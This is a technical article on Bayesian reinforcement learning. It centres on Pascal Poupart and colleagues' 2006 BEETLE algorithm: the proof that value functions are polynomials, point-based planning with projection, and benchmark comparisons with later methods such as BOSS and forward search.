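# Pascal Poupart's Bayesian reinforcement learning and the BEETLE algorithm

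## Exploration as planning over beliefs, before 2006

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a game-playing program uses rewards to learn how to act in an environment whose workings it does not fully know. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a probability distribution over those workings and updates it as it observes the effects of its actions. In 2006 Pascal Poupart, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, published a planning algorithm for such agents with Nikos Vlassis, Jesse Hoey and Kevin Regan. They called it BEETLE, for Bayesian Exploration Exploitation Tradeoff in LEarning.

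In *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) noted that researchers had proposed reinforcement learning for agents that learn on the job, but mostly trained their agents in simulators. Learning took too many trials to be practical in the real world, where a trial can end in a crashed helicopter. Model-free methods, which adjust a policy or value estimates directly from experience, needed the most trials. Model-based methods estimate how the environment responds and plan with that estimate. They can start from prior knowledge and so need fewer trials. A Bayesian model-based method can in principle optimally balance using what it knows with learning more, but this took a great deal of computation.

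### The unknown environment and the belief

The usual description of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states s, actions a, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such move. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each can expect to earn, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected total from state s onward. For the best policy it satisfies Bellman's equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

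V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The best action maximizes the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. If T is known, a computer can start from V = 0 and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. Each application, called a Bellman backup, extends the planning horizon by one step.

A learning agent does not know T, and θ denotes all the unknown transition probabilities together. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior distribution over θ and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each move, multiplying the density at every θ by the probability of the observed move under that θ, then rescaling. The agent's current distribution over θ is its belief, b.

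Poupart and colleagues represented the belief with one Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors (p₁, …, pₖ). It has a positive count nᵢ for each outcome i, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ^(nᵢ − 1). Observing outcome i multiplies the density by pᵢ, so updating the belief only requires adding one to nᵢ.

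Suppose an action can lead to three states and the agent starts from counts (1, 1, 1), under which all probability vectors are equally likely. The average probability of each outcome is 1/3. If the agent takes the action and lands in the second state, the counts become (1, 2, 1) and the averages become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Starting from (10, 10, 10) would give the same initial averages, because the ratios between the counts are the same. But the larger total represents more confidence, so the same observation would move the second average only to 11/31, or about 0.355.

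Such an agent can see its current state s but not θ. Its problem is thus a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden, so the agent acts on a probability distribution over states. The full state is the pair (s, θ), where θ never changes. Each new state s′ that the agent reaches gives it some evidence about θ.

The agent can always compute its belief b from the transitions it has seen, so the problem can also be described as a fully observable MDP whose state is the pair (s, b). This is called the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its dynamics are fully known. Action a leads to s′ with the average probability under b, which is the count for s′ divided by the total of the counts for s and a. The belief is then updated by adding one to the count for s′. The Bayes-adaptive MDP is the same problem as the POMDP because the actions and rewards are the same, and any rule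 for choosing actions from (s, b) produces each sequence of states with the same probability in both.

Treating the belief as part of the state turns learning into planning, but in a much larger space. In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) give the number of reachable pairs of state and belief as |S|ᵗ for a horizon of t steps, where |S| is the number of states. This assumes that every state can follow every other. With five states and ten steps, there are already nearly ten million pairs.

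### Two Bellman equations

For the Bayes-adaptive MDP, Bellman's equation reads

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, b, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, b′)]

where b′ is the belief after the agent has seen action a take it from s to s′. Poupart and colleagues compared this with the equation for pure exploitation:

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, b, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, b)]

The second equation differs from the first only in having b instead of b′ at the end. An agent that plans with it still updates its belief after every real step, but does not account for future updates when planning. It solves the average model under its current belief and acts as if that model were true, a rule known as the exploit heuristic.

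A small example shows how this loses reward. An agent acts twice, with no discounting. A safe action gives a reward of 0.55. A risky action gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability θ, which is the same both times, and 0 otherwise. The prior over θ is uniform, so the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5. An agent that acts on averages chooses the safe action twice, for a total of 1.10.

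If the agent tries the risky action first, it succeeds half the time. After a success, the counts for success and failure go from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and the average for θ rises to 2/3, so the agent repeats the risky action. After a failure, the average falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to the safe action. This plan's expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108. Trying the risky action lowers the expected reward at the first step by 0.05 but raises it at the second from 0.55 to 0.608. The fixed-belief equation leaves out that gain and gives the same first move a value of 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, so an agent using it rejects the move. The advantage of exploring is small here, and a safe payment above 5/9 (about 0.556) would make the safe action the better first choice, but the advantage grows with the time left to use what the agent learns. With three steps, the best plan earns 1.725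 and acting on averages earns 1.65.

The updated-belief equation has no separate term that rewards exploration. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) explained in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* that reducing uncertainty counts only for the future reward it may bring. Other methods add a bonus by hand. Kolter and Ng's Bayesian Exploration Bonus (2009), as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe it, keeps the belief fixed during planning and adds β/(1 + n) to the reward, where n is the sum of the counts for that state and action. Someone has to choose β, whereas in the updated-belief equation the prior, the rewards and the horizon determine the value of a trial.

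A policy that solves this equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the highest expected total reward averaged over the prior belief. It can still do badly in a particular environment. If θ is 0.2, for example, the exploring plan above earns 0.68 on average, while playing safe earns 1.10. In their survey chapter *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh, Poupart and colleagues similarly warn that the claim to an optimal balance assumes an accurate prior and exact computation, and that either is rare in practice. Choosing the prior is therefore a large part of designing an agent whose trials are expensive.

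### What BEETLE inherited

*Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959) made knowledge part of the state nearly half a century before BEETLE, by joining a system's physical state with an "information pattern". In its worked example, a controller tries to hold a quantity near zero while a random push of 1 or 0 arrives at each step, with an unknown probability of a 1. After m ones and n zeros, the controller needs only the current value of the quantity and the two counts. In this two-outcome problem, the updated-belief equation gives the future cost with N steps to go as an average of two costs with N − 1 steps to go, one at counts (m + 1, n) and the other at (m, n + 1), weighted by how likely each push now seems.

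Operations researchers soon took this up for Markov chains in general. In the doctoral thesis *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, Silver (1963) dropped the usual assumption that transition probabilities and rewards are both known exactly. Martin (1967) turned another thesis into the book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, which Vlassis and colleagues recommend as an overview of the period.

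The theory existed, but hardly anyone could compute with it because the number of state-and-belief pairs to examine grows exponentially with the horizon. Bellman called this the "problem of the expanding grid." One response was to use bounds to rule out candidates. The 1973 paper *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* combined an enumeration algorithm with upper and lower bounds on the return, which came from the best policies under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about the unknown probabilities.

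In 1965, Cozzolino and two co-authors had proposed a method that needed less computation, acting on the averages, as in the exploit heuristic. They also noted that if a very good policy looks bad at the outset, the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct this impression. Duff and Barto quoted this objection in the 1990s, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, and looked for a compromise between acting on the averages and full planning over beliefs. They used the theory of bandit problems, in which an agent chooses among independent reward processes and only the chosen one changes. A fairly efficient rule is optimal for these problems. The agent computes a number called the Gittins index for each process and picks the process with the highest. Duff and Barto treated each action in the current state as such a process, running until the agent returns to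 that state, and fixed the behaviour in between at the best policy for the average model. The agent could therefore weigh what it would learn from its present choice, but it did not plan to learn anything from the actions that followed before it returned. They reported no experiments.

Poupart and colleagues relied most on Duff's thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), which later authors cite for the Bayes-adaptive MDP. They took from it the POMDP formulation and the form of Bellman's equation given above. One of Duff's own attempts at computation represented the policy as a graph with a limited number of memory nodes, where each node specifies an action and each observed transition determines the next node. A gradient method then searches for a good graph. The agent tracks only its place in the graph instead of its full belief, but Ghavamzadeh and colleagues judged that many realistic problems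 would need far too many nodes.

Bayesian Q-learning, which Richard Dearden and colleagues introduced in 1998, has no model of the environment. It keeps a distribution over the long-run return of each action in each state. To keep the updates manageable, it treats these returns as independent, although Bellman's equation relates them. Their 1999 method does use a model. It samples MDPs from the Dirichlet belief and solves each one, which gives a spread of possible values for every action.

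Both methods then add the "value of perfect information" to an action's average value. This is the expected gain from learning the action's true value immediately. This one-step estimate can mislead. At the last step of the example above, the agent can no longer use anything it learns, so the safe action, worth 0.55, is better than the risky one, worth 0.50 on average under a uniform belief. But the rule still adds about 0.10 to the risky action's value, so the agent chooses it.

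Malcolm Strens's 2000 method, Bayesian dynamic programming, is simpler. The agent draws one model at random from its belief, solves it, follows the solution for a while and draws again. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The agent explores because the draws vary, but it doesn't calculate what it would learn from a particular action. Wang and colleagues found that Thompson sampling tended to explore too much. With a fresh draw before each step, it would earn about 1.07 in the two-step example, less than acting on averages. Two steps are a harsh test, though, because the method's exploration helps over longer runs.

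Wang and colleagues came closest to the updated-belief equation. Their agent builds a tree of possible futures from its current belief, updates the belief along every branch, and carries the rewards back to the root. To keep the tree small, it samples outcomes and concentrates on actions that look promising under the belief. But the agent has to build a new tree before every action, which takes computing time during operation, and the work rises steeply with the depth of the search. A finished tree also provides no policy for beliefs outside it.

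Poupart and colleagues thought these methods either computed too much while the agent was running or made drastic simplifications, such as looking only one step ahead. Computing a policy in advance would avoid both problems, but it requires a compact way to store values for a continuum of beliefs. Duff had shown that the optimal value is the highest of a family of functions, each linear in the belief. Nobody had a way of writing these functions that keeps its form after a Bellman backup, but polynomials in the unknown probabilities turned out to have this property.

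## The 2006 theorem and the BEETLE algorithm

### A function for each plan

The functions in Duff's result are α-functions. An α-function gives the value of one conditional plan for each possible setting of the unknown probabilities θ. A conditional plan specifies a first action, then a second action for each state the agent might land in, and so on up to the horizon. For an agent in state s that knew θ, the plan's expected total reward would be a single number, αₛ(θ). An agent that has only a belief b values the plan at the average of this number under b:

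αₛ(b) = ∫ b(θ) αₛ(θ) dθ

The value V(s, b) is the largest of these averages, since the agent can do no better than follow the best plan.

In the two-step example, where the safe action pays 0.55 and the risky one pays 1 with probability θ, playing safe twice is worth 1.10 at every θ, and playing risky twice is worth 2θ. The third plan is the exploring one, which starts with the risky action and switches only after a failure. A success brings 1 and then another θ on average, while a failure brings 0 and then 0.55, so this plan has

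α(θ) = θ(1 + θ) + (1 − θ)(0 + 0.55) = 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ²

Three more plans exist, such as playing safe first and risky second, but under every belief at least one of the plans above does as well or better.

To compare the plans, the agent needs only the averages of θ and θ². With a count of m for success and n for failure, these are m/(m + n) and m(m + 1)/[(m + n)(m + n + 1)]. The table gives each plan's value under four beliefs, with two steps to go.

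| Counts (success, failure) | Safe twice | Risky twice | Risky, then repeat or switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | **1.10** | 1.00 | **1.108** |
| (1, 2) | **1.10** | 0.667 | 0.867 |
| (2, 1) | 1.10 | 1.333 | **1.35** |
| (3, 1) | 1.10 | **1.50** | 1.488 |

Bold marks the best value in each row and any other value within 0.01 of it. The third plan is best under the uniform belief and after one success. After one failure, the safe action is better. After two successes, the agent would keep choosing the risky action even if the next attempt failed.

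An agent that knew θ would never need the third plan. It beats playing safe twice only when θ is above 0.55, and playing risky twice only when θ is below 0.55. It is best under the uniform belief because it is never the worst of the three plans. Exploring therefore helps only when the agent averages over θ.

Each average is linear in b, so the value function, which is their maximum, is convex and piecewise linear. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik proved this in 1973 for POMDPs with finitely many states, where an α-function is a list of numbers, or α-vector. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for Continuous POMDPs* (2006), Porta, Vlassis and colleagues proved it for continuous states, with a finite horizon and finitely many actions and observations. This holds when the value is written as a function of the probabilities that the belief assigns. In *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning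 in Partially Observable Domains* (2007), Poupart and Vlassis noted that a value function written in terms of Dirichlet counts is generally neither linear nor convex, which makes it hard to work with.

### Why the functions are polynomials

Poupart and colleagues proved that α-functions in Bayesian reinforcement learning are multivariate polynomials. Each α-function is a sum of terms, and each term is a constant times powers of the unknown probabilities, as in 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ².

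The proof is by induction on the number of steps to go. With no steps left, the only α-function is zero, which is a polynomial. Now suppose that all the α-functions for k steps are polynomials. To find the best function for k + 1 steps at a state s and belief b, the agent first considers each action a and next state s′. It updates the belief for that move and finds the k-step function with the highest average under the updated belief. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total and combines the functions it found for that action:

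αₛ(θ) = Σₛ′ θ(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ αₛ′(θ)]

Here θ(s, a, s′) is the unknown probability of moving from state s to s′ under action a. The reward is a constant, so adding it to a polynomial gives another polynomial. Multiplying by θ(s, a, s′) raises the exponent of θ(s, a, s′) by one in every term, so the result is still a polynomial. The sum over next states is therefore also a polynomial, which completes the proof.

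In the example, the first backup turns zero into 0.55 for the safe action and θ for the risky one. The second combines these into the quadratic above.

The agent must choose among functions by their averages under a belief before it combines them. In slides from a talk, Poupart and colleagues shorten the proof by taking the maximum separately at each θ. Read literally, that describes an agent that already knows θ. Such an agent would earn about 1.30 on average in the example, compared with 1.108 for one that must learn θ by trying actions.

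The polynomial form also lets the agent compute the averages without numerical integration, because under a Dirichlet belief the average of any product of powers is a ratio of products of counts, as with θ² above.

The induction covers any finite number of steps. Over an infinite horizon, the value of a single plan need not be a polynomial. For example, if an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and continues with probability θ after each step, its expected discounted total is 1/(1 − γθ). Successive backups produce the polynomials 1, 1 + γθ, 1 + γθ + γ²θ² and so on, which converge to this value.

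### The cost of the exact form

The value function can still take a lot of computation even though its form is known. Each backup sums polynomials for up to |S| next states, so it can multiply the number of terms by |S|. With five states and the 30 backups that Poupart and colleagues used in their tests, there can be up to 5³⁰ terms, or about 9 × 10²⁰.

Many of these terms contain the same powers and can merge. A polynomial of degree n in d free parameters has at most C(n + d, d) distinct terms, where C(n + d, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from n + d. Poupart and colleagues did not give this count, but it follows from each backup raising the degree by at most one. Merging solves the problem only when there are few unknowns. After 30 backups, the limit is 496 terms for two free parameters, but about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ for 40, the number in a five-state, two-action problem with completely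 unknown dynamics.

The number of functions also grows. Porta and colleagues showed that an exact backup of M functions can produce up to |A| × M^|O| new ones, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of possible observations. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the observation is the next state. With two actions and five states, one function can become 2 after the first backup, 64 after the second, and more than two billion after the third. Many of these are never the best at any belief, but finding and removing them also takes computation.

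### Planning in advance

BEETLE limits the number of functions by using point-based value iteration, which plans only at a sample of beliefs. It simulates several runs of a random or default policy, starting from the prior, and collects the state-belief pairs that occur. It then performs backups only at those pairs, producing at most one new function per pair at each stage.

BEETLE extends Perseus, a 2005 algorithm for POMDPs with known dynamics. As Spaan and Vlassis (2011) explain in *Perseus*, one backup often improves the value at many beliefs, so Perseus need not back up all of them. At each stage, it picks a sampled belief at random and computes a new α-vector there. It keeps the new vector if it is at least as good at that belief as the old ones, and otherwise keeps the best old one. It then sets aside every sampled belief whose value is now at least as high as before, and picks again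 from the rest until none remain. The simpler pseudocode in Poupart and colleagues' slides backs up every sampled belief.

An α-function is defined for every θ, so it also gives a value at beliefs outside the sample, but the accuracy of that value depends on the sample. Spaan and Vlassis noted that an agent following an optimal policy would probably visit only a small part of a randomly collected set. They suggested drawing new samples with the latest policy, but did not test this. A learning agent's beliefs are even harder to cover, because its counts only grow and it never returns to an earlier belief.

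To limit the number of terms, BEETLE replaces each new polynomial with a combination of fixed basis functions, c₁φ₁(θ) + c₂φ₂(θ) + …, a step called projection. Poupart and colleagues proposed two ways to choose the coefficients. One minimizes the squared error over all θ:

∫ [α(θ) − Σᵢ cᵢ φᵢ(θ)]² dθ

The other minimizes the squared error in the averages at the sampled beliefs:

Σ_b [α(b) − Σᵢ cᵢ φᵢ(b)]²

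In both cases, the best coefficients come from solving a system of linear equations. The first method is faster and treats all θ equally. The second can be more accurate at the beliefs the agent will meet, if the sample represents them well. Poupart and colleagues used the first method in their tests.

Poupart and his coauthors used sampled beliefs as the basis functions. A Dirichlet density is a product of powers, and a backup multiplies an α-function by the same factor θ(s, a, s′) that an observed move contributes to the belief. Beliefs and α-functions therefore have similar terms.

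This choice is also useful when the fit is over all θ, because the fitted function then has the same average as the original under every basis belief. The error of a least-squares fit averages to zero under every density in the basis. Suppose the basis in the two-step example consists of the beliefs with counts (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their densities are 2θ and 2(1 − θ), and combining them can produce any straight line in θ. The closest line to 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ² is about 0.383 + 1.45θ. The line and the quadratic have exactly the same averages under the two basis beliefs, 1.35 and 0.867.

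At other beliefs, projection can change the agent's decision. With counts (2, 2) and two steps to go, exploring is worth 1.075 and playing safe is worth 1.10, so the agent should play safe. But the line overestimates the value of exploring as 1.108, so the agent explores. More basis functions would reduce such errors, but each backup builds on functions that earlier projections have altered.

The fixed basis also makes backups cheap. Multiplying a given basis function by θ(s, a, s′) and projecting the result gives the same answer every time, so BEETLE computes these answers once and stores them in a matrix M(s, a, s′). It stores the coefficients of each reward in a vector r(s, a, s′). If the vector cₛ holds the coefficients of an α-function, a backup becomes

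cₛ = Σₛ′ M(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ cₛ′]

For their tests, Poupart and colleagues sampled 2,000 beliefs and took the first 200 linearly independent ones as the basis. With this basis, a problem with five states and two actions needs 50 matrices of 40,000 entries each, or two million numbers in all.

All of this happens before the agent starts to act. After each move, the agent adds one to a count, finds the α-function with the highest average under its current belief, and takes the action attached to that function. The policy never changes, but the agent still learns, because the policy assigns actions to beliefs and the belief changes with every move. Poupart and colleagues argued that planning in advance suits robots, elevators and assistive devices, because a laboratory computer can spend hours on planning but the device must often act within a fraction of a second. They acknowledged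 that a policy computed in advance has to work for many possible environments and may be poor at some beliefs.

### How far the solution is analytic

The word "analytic" in the paper's title applies to the theorem, which gives the exact form of the value function, but not to BEETLE as a whole, which the paper calls approximate. Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, wrote that BEETLE rests on "an optimal construction" but that "sufficient conditions for its optimality are not known".

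In *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) proved that planning at sampled beliefs gives an error of at most (R_max − R_min) δ/(1 − γ)², where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one. They proved this only for POMDPs with finitely many states and without projection, so it does not cover BEETLE.

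Dimitrakakis also described BEETLE's value function as a lower bound on the optimal value. That is true of point-based backups without projection, because each function then gives the value of a real plan, which cannot exceed the optimum. A projected function need not correspond to any plan, so it can exceed the optimum. In the example with counts (2, 2), the line's value is 1.108, while the true optimum is 1.10.

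### Reducing the number of unknowns

BEETLE is most practical when the agent has few probabilities to learn. Poupart and colleagues argued that this is common, because designers usually know something about the environment. Designers often know that several unknown probabilities are equal, and can "tie" them by giving them a single parameter.

One of their test problems, the chain, has five states and two actions, and the agent sometimes slips and performs the opposite action. In the tied version, only the chance of slipping is unknown, and it is the same for both actions, so there is one parameter to learn. In the semi-tied version, each action has its own chance of slipping, so there are two. In the full version, the agent knows none of the transition probabilities and has 40 to learn.

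Tying also speeds up learning, because every move in every state is evidence about the same parameter. It removes much of the need for projection too, since after 30 backups an exact polynomial in one parameter has at most 31 coefficients, fewer than the 200 that BEETLE used to approximate it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues considered tying, or other knowledge of a problem's structure, the key to applying BEETLE in larger domains.

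A factored model also reduces the number of unknowns. It describes the state by several variables and specifies which current variables influence each one's next value. For example, ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 states, so a full table for one action has about a million free probabilities. If each variable's next value depends on only two current variables, the model needs four probabilities per variable, or 40 in total. The probability of a move is a product of several unknowns, one per variable. Each observed move adds one to several counts, and each backup raises several powers, so the α-functions are still polynomials.

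Poupart and colleagues handled unknown rewards the same way, treating the reward as one more state variable with a finite number of possible values. The agent learns the probabilities of these values like any others. For continuous rewards, they suggested dividing the range into sufficiently small steps, though smaller steps give the agent more probabilities to learn.

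## How BEETLE performed against other methods, 2006 to 2013

### The chain and the handwashing assistant

Poupart and colleagues tested BEETLE on two problems. The first was the five-state chain, in which one action moves the agent forward one state and the other sends it back to state 1. Every return to state 1 gives a reward of 2. Moving forward gives no reward until the agent reaches state 5, where each further successful forward action gives a reward of 10 and leaves the agent in place. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and its action has the effect of the other one.

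The best policy is always to advance. An agent that does so is in state 5 whenever its last four moves all succeeded, which has probability 0.8⁴. In 1,000 steps it therefore earns about

1,000 × (0.8⁴ × 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 3,677

which is the optimum that Poupart and colleagues reported. Starting from state 1 costs about 13 points, because the agent cannot earn a 10 in its first four steps. They gave no figure for an agent that always resets, but swapping 0.8 and 0.2 in the formula gives about 1,603. Choosing actions at random would earn about 1,313. A score near 1,600 therefore suggests that the agent has settled for the small reward and never learned how to reach the large one.

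The second problem came from a system that gives audio prompts to people with cognitive disabilities while they wash their hands. Poupart and colleagues used a simplified version with nine stages. At each stage the system either does nothing or gives a prompt. The user then does nothing, takes the best next action, takes the second-best one, or goes backwards, for example by putting soap on clean hands. A prompt usually makes the best action more likely. Users differ in how often they do each of these things, so the system has to learn about each user while helping them. Unsuitable prompts are frustrating. The behaviour probabilities in the tied version are the same at every stage and with or without a prompt, while those in the semi-tied version depend on whether the system gives a prompt.

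Each score is the average undiscounted total reward over 500 runs of 1,000 steps. BEETLE started from a uniform prior and used the 2,000 sampled beliefs, 200 basis functions and 30 backups mentioned above. The experiments compared it with two other methods. The first, the exploit heuristic, solves the average model again after every move. The second replaced each unknown distribution with 100 randomly chosen candidates and solved the resulting POMDP with Perseus. That POMDP has |S| × 100ᵏ states for k unknown distributions, which comes to 50,000 for the semi-tied chain, with two unknown distributions, and 5 × 10²⁰ for the full chain, with ten (one for each state-action pair).

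| Problem | Unknowns | Optimum | Discretized POMDP | Exploit heuristic | BEETLE | BEETLE's planning time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, tied | 1 | 3,677 | 3,661 ± 27 | 3,642 ± 43 | 3,650 ± 41 | 1.9 |
| Chain, semi-tied | 2 | 3,677 | 3,651 ± 32 | 3,257 ± 124 | 3,648 ± 41 | 2.6 |
| Chain, full | 40 | 3,677 | out of memory | 3,078 ± 49 | 1,754 ± 42 | 32.8 |
| Handwashing, tied | 4 | 1,153 | 1,149 ± 12 | 1,133 ± 12 | 1,146 ± 12 | 14.4 |
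| Handwashing, semi-tied | 8 | 1,153 | 990 ± 8 | 991 ± 31 | 1,082 ± 17 | 55.7 |
| Handwashing, full | 270 | 1,083 | out of memory | 297 ± 10 | 385 ± 10 | 133.6 |

All three methods were close to the optimum on the tied chain. Every move there is equally informative, so the agent has no reason to explore, and Poupart and colleagues noted that the exploit heuristic is provably optimal in this case.

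The semi-tied chain does require exploration. Suppose an agent using the exploit heuristic starts by resetting and learns that this action slips 20% of the time. It has no evidence about the other action, so it assumes that advancing fails half the time. Under these estimates, always advancing would earn 1,313 points in 1,000 steps, while always resetting would earn 1,603. The agent therefore keeps resetting in the first two states and tries to advance only after two slips in a row have carried it to state 3. BEETLE scored about 390 points more than this heuristic. Its best result in the table is probably the one on semi-tied handwashing, because neither simpler method came close and the problem has a practical origin.

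BEETLE did badly on the full chain. It scored 1,754, only about 150 points more than an agent would by always resetting. Poupart and colleagues blamed the difficulty of planning in advance for every possible model. BEETLE's planning horizon may also have contributed. Its 30 backups look only 30 steps ahead, while the score covers 1,000, so BEETLE gives too little weight to the lasting benefit of exploring. That cannot be the main cause, though, since the exploit heuristic gives this benefit no weight and scored 3,078. On full handwashing BEETLE beat the heuristic, but neither scored much more than a third of the optimum.

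The planning times are for a Matlab program. Poupart and colleagues reported that a nearly finished C version was 10 to 100 times faster. Even in Matlab, BEETLE chose each action in less than 0.3 seconds, so it could act quickly after slow planning, as intended.

### Starting with better information

Poupart and colleagues also tested BEETLE with priors weighted towards the true probabilities, setting each Dirichlet count to 1 plus k times the true probability and raising k from 0 to 30. For the advance action in state 1 of the chain, k = 10 gives counts of 3 for staying in state 1, 9 for reaching state 2 and 1 for each of the other states. This raises the average probability of a successful advance from 0.2 under the uniform prior (k = 0) to 0.6. At k = 30, it is about 0.71.

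| Problem | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, full | 1,754 ± 42 | 3,453 ± 47 | 2,034 ± 57 | 3,656 ± 32 |
| Handwashing, semi-tied | 1,082 ± 17 | 1,056 ± 18 | 1,097 ± 17 | 1,106 ± 16 |
| Handwashing, full | 385 ± 10 | 540 ± 10 | 1,056 ± 12 | 1,056 ± 12 |

With the strongest prior, BEETLE came close to the optimum on both full problems. But its score on the full chain fell by more than 1,400 points between k = 10 and k = 20, far more than the reported spread. Poupart and colleagues wrote that stronger priors "generally improve" performance and did not explain the drop. More correct information should make the problem easier, so the most likely cause is BEETLE's approximation. Changing the prior changes which beliefs BEETLE samples and which of them become basis functions, and some samples may give much worse policies than others. If so, a better prior would not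 reliably give a better policy. The test used only priors centred on the true model, so it does not show how BEETLE would perform with a confident but mistaken prior.

### Replanning with sampled models

*A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2009) proposed BOSS, for Best of Sampled Set. BOSS draws K complete models from the belief at the start, and again whenever the agent has tried some action in some state B times, and merges them into one MDP. In each state of the merged MDP, the agent picks both an action and which of the K models will determine the outcome. The agent solves this MDP and follows the solution until the next draw.

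This makes the agent optimistic, since every state is worth at least as much in the merged MDP as in the most favourable sampled model. A rarely tried action will look good in at least one of the models, so the agent tries it. As evidence accumulates, the samples become more alike and the agent becomes less optimistic. Asmuth and colleagues proved that, for suitable K and B, the agent acts nearly optimally with high probability on all but a limited number of steps, provided that the environment is drawn from the prior.

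With K = 5 and B = 10, BOSS scored 3,657 on the tied chain, 3,651 on the semi-tied chain and 3,003 on the full chain. On the full chain, it scored far above BEETLE but slightly below the exploit heuristic. Strens's Bayesian dynamic programming, which acts on one sampled model at a time, had scored 3,158 there, so optimism does not explain why BOSS beat BEETLE. BOSS, the exploit heuristic and Bayesian dynamic programming all replan as evidence arrives, so they never need a policy for every possible belief.

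Another method that plans in advance, as BEETLE does, gives some support to this explanation. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Won and colleagues, 2012) introduced this method, in which the designer draws K complete models from the prior and assumes that one of them is true. The hidden part of the state is then a number from 1 to K, so the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP with |S| × K states, which existing software can solve. The prior can have any form that allows sampling. Drawing complete models avoids the rapid growth in the number of states that made the discretized POMDP of 2006 impractical. With K = 1,000, the full chain has 5,000 states. Wang, Won and colleagues also proved an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K and grows with the size of the policy.

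This method scored 3,618 on the semi-tied chain with 1,000 models, but only 1,646 on the full chain, where using 10 or 100 models instead made little difference. Wang, Won and colleagues suspected that no sampled model was close to the true one, because even 1,000 points are very sparse in a space of 40 dimensions. To check, they added the true model, which would be unknown in practice, to the samples, and the score rose to about 3,640. The method could evidently solve the problem when the samples included the true model.

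In *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012), Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet reran the exploit heuristic on the chain and tested Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus. Kolter and Ng had proved in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that an agent with this bonus comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. The table below shows the 2012 scores converted to the original reward scale.

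| Method | When it plans | Chain, semi-tied | Chain, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEETLE | in advance | 3,648 | 1,754 |
| Monte Carlo Bayesian RL, 1,000 models | in advance | 3,618 | 1,646 |
| BOSS | during the run | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| Bayesian dynamic programming | during the run | not reported | 3,158 |
| Exploit heuristic, 2006 | during the run | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| Exploit heuristic, 2012 | during the run | 3,549 | 2,302 |
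| Exploration bonus, β = 1 | during the run | 3,625 | 3,430 |
| Exploration bonus, β = 150 | during the run | 2,975 | 1,652 |

The bonus gave the best score on the full chain with β = 1 and one of the worst with β = 150, so planning during the run does not guarantee a good score. The exploit heuristic's score on the full chain also fell by nearly 800 points between the two papers. Araya-López and colleagues did not comment on the difference. Both actions look the same under a uniform prior, so a detail such as how the program breaks ties could have affected the score. BEETLE's scores are also less certain because all three later papers copied the 2006 results instead of running BEETLE again, so the scores rest on one implementation.

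### Searching from the current belief

BOSS and the exploit heuristic replan often but do not plan over future beliefs. Two methods from 2011 and 2012 combined frequent replanning with the updated-belief equation that BEETLE is designed to solve. Both search forward from the agent's current state and belief, as Wang and colleagues did in 2005.

In 2011, Asmuth and Littman's *Learning is planning* introduced BFS3 (Bayesian Forward Search Sparse Sampling). For each action, BFS3 samples several next states and updates the belief for each. From each resulting state-belief pair, it simulates several trajectories to a fixed depth, keeping an upper and a lower bound on the value of every pair it visits. At each step of a trajectory, it chooses the action with the highest upper bound, then follows the sampled outcome with the widest gap between its bounds, giving more weight to frequent outcomes.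 Bellman backups carry the new bounds towards the root, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

Asmuth and Littman described the number of trajectories as a "computational resources knob". They tested its effect in Wumpus World, a small maze with pits and a monster that the agent can detect only from neighbouring cells. The average score rose from 0.267 with 500 trajectories per step to 0.358 with 1,000 and 0.499 with 5,000. A tuned exploration bonus, which is a simpler method, scored about the same as the longest search, at 0.508.

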